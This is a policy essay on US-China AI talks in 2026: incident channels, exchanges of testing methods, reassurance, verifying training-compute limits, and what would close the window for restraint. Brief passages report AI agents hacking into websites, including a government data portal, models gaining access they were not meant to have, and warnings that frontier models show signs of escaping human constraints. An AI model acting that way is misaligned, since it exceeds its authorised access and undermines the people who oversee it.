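A state can make its own nuclear forces safer without asking anyone, but short of force it needs a rival's consent to limit that rival's AI. The possible agreements range from a promise to report accidents to a treaty with inspectors, and they demand increasing trust:

| Agreement | What a state gives | What it risks if the other side cheats |
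|---|---|---|
| Notification of incidents | Warnings about accidents with its AI systems | Little, beyond having admitted its own accidents |
| Exchange of testing methods | Knowledge of how it looks for dangerous abilities | Some know-how |
| Reassurance by the leading state | The leader gives up some uses of its lead | States that believed the leader could lose their independence |
| Verified limits on training or deployment | Models it could have built, and information about its AI sites | Its position in AI, and secrets it cannot take back |

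### Why verified limits are rare

In 2020, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why states seldom agree to limit arms, when two rivals that each halved their weapons would be about as safe from each other as before and would save a great deal of money. They argued that sometimes any monitoring thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal too many secrets, so talks fail even if both sides want a deal. They found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that these failures account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

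Suppose a state would gain 60 by cheating undetected and lose 40 if caught. It will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 60 per cent. If each inspection has an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing a violation, four inspections give a 59 per cent chance and five give 67 per cent, so the agreement needs five. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 20 to each state and that each inspection reveals secrets worth 3. Five inspections then reveal secrets worth 15, and both states can accept them. If military work shares the site and each inspection reveals secrets worth 5, the total rises to 25 and neither state will sign.

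A better instrument could save the deal. If it doubled the chance of detection per inspection to 40 per cent, two inspections would be enough and would cost only 10. Even governments that doubt they will ever trust each other have good reason to fund research on verification.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese presidents agreed at their May summit in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argued such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, Chinese officials might say little in the talks to avoid giving Washington that insight.

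A near-accident that spring had shown one use for such contacts. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, recounts a CNN report about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. An American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to study the ship, and the resulting report said it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

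CNN published the story on 18 September, and eight days later the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents. The Huxiu article suggests that the two events are connected. The timing is consistent with that, but neither government has linked them, and the two had agreed months earlier to hold AI talks.

The first session took place during trade talks in New York on 20 September, under Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed the session was part of the two countries' trade consultations. This link gives the AI talks regular meetings and senior attention, but a trade dispute could interrupt them. The American side kept chip export controls off the agenda.

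*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two countries' official announcements side by side, and they are nearly identical. Both promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference would matter in a treaty, because a limit on superintelligence could mean a limit on systems that do not yet exist.

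The U.S. and Chinese militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters at the time that the United States would not slow down and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above most estimates for public models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted chip rentals. They announced no major breakthrough. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

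Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to define a major operation and decide how much a human must do.

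The understanding covers more than the 2024 Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is less firm because the main evidence for it is Bessent's account. It would not have prevented the cargo-ship incident, because people were involved in that decision from the start and the danger came from their trust in a false report. A more useful rule would require someone to check the original evidence before acting on an AI system's conclusion.

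The two sides set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

### China's official positions

Chinese officials support talks on AI safety and condemn American controls, often in the same week. Xi said in Shenzhen that China and the United States should work together against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). After the September summit, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)).

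In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay makes it harder to argue that Beijing sees loss of control as a concern only for foreigners, though it doesn't commit the government to any limit.

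On 1 December China's commerce ministry said the American rules on remote computing and advanced chips were meant to suppress China's AI development (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain" (Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*). The two positions are consistent if Beijing wants to reduce shared dangers without accepting a permanent American lead.

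Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The article also dismisses three-way nuclear arms talks as unfair while China's arsenal is far smaller than those of Russia and the United States. China could make the same objection to an AI agreement that froze each country's stock of chips, since the United States has many times more. A cap on the size of any single training run would apply equally to both countries, so Beijing might find it easier to accept.

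### What the incident channel has to define

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up the original hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It was a teleprinter link with no telephone, and the written text gave each side a record and time to translate.

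The US-Soviet hotline needed few rules because it connected the two governments that controlled the weapons, and their leaders could recognise a nuclear crisis. AI incidents are harder to recognise, and a private company may be responsible. The two countries' 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is a closer model because it named events that required immediate notice, such as an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon or an unidentified object on a missile-warning system.

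EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed just before the Shenzhen meeting that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Huxiu commentary says the main dispute is over who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security. China, it says, insists on reciprocity and does not want the United States to set the definition alone. These questions could have fairly simple answers:

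| Term | What is unclear | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Whether it includes a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash | An AI system acts without government orders against the other country's armed forces or essential services; either side can declare an incident |
| Sender | Which office speaks for each government | One office on each side, staffed day and night, with authority to demand facts from companies |
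| Deadline | How long a government may investigate first | A first notice within six hours of learning of the incident, even if the cause is unknown, and a fuller report within three days |
| Response | What the recipient must do | Confirm receipt within an hour, keep the evidence and hold off retaliation for an agreed period unless the harm continues |

Suppose an American laboratory's agents break into a Chinese power company at midnight. This is plausible, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The laboratory notices at six in the morning and tells Washington at eight. Under these rules, Washington would tell Beijing by two in the afternoon that the United States had not ordered the intrusion, which company was responsible and whether it had shut the agents down. But Washington can send that message only if domestic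 law requires the laboratory to report such accidents promptly.

Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how the US or China would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). A hostile state could also use the channel to call its attack an accident.

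Suppose Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. An honest government would always send a notice, and an attacker would send a false one half the time. Receiving a notice then raises the probability of an accident to only 67 per cent. If the sender also had to stop the intrusion within an hour and hand over the agents' records, and an attacker would do this only 10 per cent of the time, the probability would rise to 91 per cent. The notice is therefore most useful when it comes with an action an attacker would not want to take.

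When two governments share records of an incident involving AI agents, they can expose secrets, such as how the agents found a flaw. The first notice should list the affected systems and the steps to stop the harm, and the governments could give the technical details to a small group of engineers later. If an agent runs on an open-weight model in a third country, both governments may be unable to stop it, but they could still tell each other what they know.

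A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Monthly test messages would show that the equipment worked, but not whether officials would be willing to use it in a real incident.

### Exchanging testing methods

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange requires more trust than notification because the other side could misuse the tests. A set of tasks that measures hacking skill could also be used to train a model to hack, and a developer that knows the questions can tune its model to pass.

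Governments could avoid most of this risk by sharing how they test while keeping the tasks private. They might explain how many attempts they allow, how much computing power each attempt may use, and whether they switch off safeguards first. They could also share mistakes, such as the router error that gave models extra access on the Zero Energy network. Publishing these methods would also help universities and smaller countries.

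In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release an AI system. Each government could enforce these duties on its own companies, so neither would have to inspect the other's laboratories. But neither could be sure the other was enforcing them.

American researchers can download Chinese open-weight models to check China's claims, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. Giving Chinese government testers a small amount of supervised access would make the exchange more equal. The American companies would reasonably want strict limits on the number of questions testers could ask, to prevent distillation.

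### How a leading state could reassure others

*Demonstrating Restraint* describes a strategy in which the United States shows convincingly that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's existence, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage.

The paper distinguishes costly signals from foreclosure guarantees. Costly signals are actions that would be damaging for a state with bad intentions, such as a public promise that would hurt its reputation if broken. Foreclosure guarantees go further by making the feared act very hard or impossible. The paper sketches measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern models' behaviour, and using hardware to keep models from gaining certain abilities.

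Costly signals have two problems. First, nobody could hold a dominant state to its promises, as Delaney also warned. If the United States would lose 50 points in reputation by breaking its word but gain 1,000 from dominance, its promise would mean little. Second, intentions can change. A rival might believe Trump and still worry about whoever takes office in two years.

Reassurance is easier while rivals remain uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 60 per cent chance that it would then threaten China's survival. Multiplied together, these figures give about a 22 per cent chance of such a threat. If American restraint halves the last figure, that chance falls to 11 per cent. This could be enough to dissuade Chinese leaders from war if they would consider it only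 above 15 per cent, even though they would still not trust the United States.

Promises would have to cover companies as well as the armed forces. The paper cites research on Chinese military writers, who treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, AlphaGo, as a sign of American state power. Foreclosure guarantees also raise Coe and Vaynman's problem again. A rule inside a military model reassures Beijing only if Beijing can check that the deployed model contains it, but that inspection might reveal how the model works.

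For now, the least ambitious reassurances may be the most credible. The United States and China could each promise not to use AI to attack the other's nuclear command and state which military uses of AI they have ruled out. Trump's remark that he is not looking to open up American AI weakens general promises of goodwill more than it weakens narrow commitments like these.

### What verification can detect

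A verified limit needs checks that together cover the chips, the sites and the work:

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | New chips that leave a factory and do not reach a declared site | Unrecorded chips sold earlier or smuggled, and how owners use declared chips |
| Data-centre inspection | Missing or extra chips, and tampering with monitoring equipment | Undeclared sites, closed military sites and changes between visits |
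| Records of training runs | A declared run that exceeds the limit | Runs that nobody recorded |
| Power monitoring | Large, steady electricity use at an undeclared site | Small sites, sites inside large factories, and what the chips compute |
| Network monitoring | Heavy traffic between sites that train one model together | Training at a single site, and well-disguised traffic |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that new chips will be much easier for governments to track than chips already sold, because few factories make them. Smuggled chips are the hardest to find. States that expect a ban might also stockpile chips in advance, and armed forces may refuse to let anyone count theirs. A state that declares all its chips must still convince its rivals that it has no others.

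Inspectors need a way to detect forged training records, and the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one in 2023. A developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and keeps a record of the data and code it used in between. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random, repeat the calculations and see whether they get matching weights. They can then expose a false account of a training run without repeating all of it. But they need access to the data, code and weights, which are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets, so both sides would have to trust the people and machines that do the checking.

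Ideally, monitors would distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) without revealing anything else. Barnett notes that if rivals did not trust such monitors, they could demand full visibility into the work. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off. Inspectors could easily confirm this, but hospitals and businesses would lose the services that ran on those chips.

### A limit on training compute

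Suppose the United States and China ban training runs above 10^26 operations and require owners to register any cluster with the computing power of 1,000 or more H100 chips. Inspectors visit the registered clusters. Anyone who wants to break the ban then has to use hidden chips or disguise a run at a registered cluster.

At 40 per cent efficiency, an H100 completes about 1.25 × 10^22 operations in a year. The number of hidden chips a cheat needs to reach the limit in a year is therefore

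10^26 / (1.25 × 10^22) = 8,000

If a country owns the equivalent of a million H100 chips, a register that accounts for 99 per cent of them leaves 10,000 missing. A hidden site running those 10,000 would draw about 10 megawatts before cooling, which could pass for a factory's ordinary demand.

The longer a hidden site operates, the more likely it is to be found. If intelligence agencies have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each month, they have a 72 per cent chance of finding it within a year. A cheat with 32,000 chips could finish in three months, and at the same monthly rate the chance of detection would be only 27 per cent. But a site that size would need 40 megawatts and four times as many missing chips as the year-long project, so the monthly chance should be higher.

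The cheat could also spread the work over eight or nine clusters, each just below the registration threshold. The clusters would have to exchange results, which might show up in network traffic. Governments could lower the threshold or limit the memory in unregistered clusters, as Barnett suggests. A lower threshold would catch more cheats but also bring more universities and small companies under inspection.

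Better algorithms would erode the limit even if nobody cheated. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The table shows how many hidden H100s would be enough to train, within a year, a model as capable as today's 10^26-operation model:

| Yearly improvement | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
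| 3 times | 8,000 | 2,700 | 890 |
| 10 times | 8,000 | 800 | 80 |
| 60 times | 8,000 | 130 | 2 |

Even at the slowest rate of improvement, an unregistered cluster would be large enough within two years. The two states could keep lowering the limit. With threefold improvement a year, the limit would be about 10^24 operations after four years, still well above what AlphaFold 2 needed. With sixtyfold improvement a year, it would fall to about 3 × 10^22 after two years. A limit that low would begin to affect scientific models and would be nearly impossible to enforce.

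The alternative is to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks some restriction would be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months, and suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them about their work. This would harm open science more than any other part of the scheme. The same discoveries make medical and business models cheaper, and researchers often cannot predict which ones will also make a dangerous model easier to build. A government could reasonably accept a training limit that lasts a year or two but refuse to police research to make the limit last longer.

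### How the chance to set limits could be lost

Barnett works at MIRI, the institute that criticised MAIM's late warning line, and asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they must. *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could take that choice away and rates how hard each would be to undo:

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods or longer computation at the time of use; the development of catastrophically dangerous models; their release; the release of autonomous models |
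| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; training spread across many sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Subverted monitoring; the influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

A later government could reverse most of the political obstacles that dominate today's talks, but several technical changes are permanent. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could help build a more dangerous successor, or if someone could modify it to do so. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once it exists, its owners cannot prove they have deleted every copy, because the files fit on ordinary storage. Controlling such a model would mean watching many small clusters instead of a few very large ones.

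The definition is too broad. AI already does a growing share of laboratories' research, so a strict reader could conclude that the first such models exist, while a loose reader could wait until a model causes a disaster. Barnett accepts that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return arrives, and therefore recommends acting early. Critics can answer that the same argument would justify restrictions at almost any time.

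The stronger case is for preparations that would be useful even without a ban. A register of new AI chips would help enforce export controls now and make a training limit possible later. It could exempt small purchases by universities. Governments can start one without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, and each year they wait adds chips that inspectors would later have to find. Research on monitors that can verify a limit while revealing little else would also help, since neither the United States nor China is likely to accept inspections that expose its military work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right, each country would have to begin these preparations on its own, and the two could use their dialogue to compare them.
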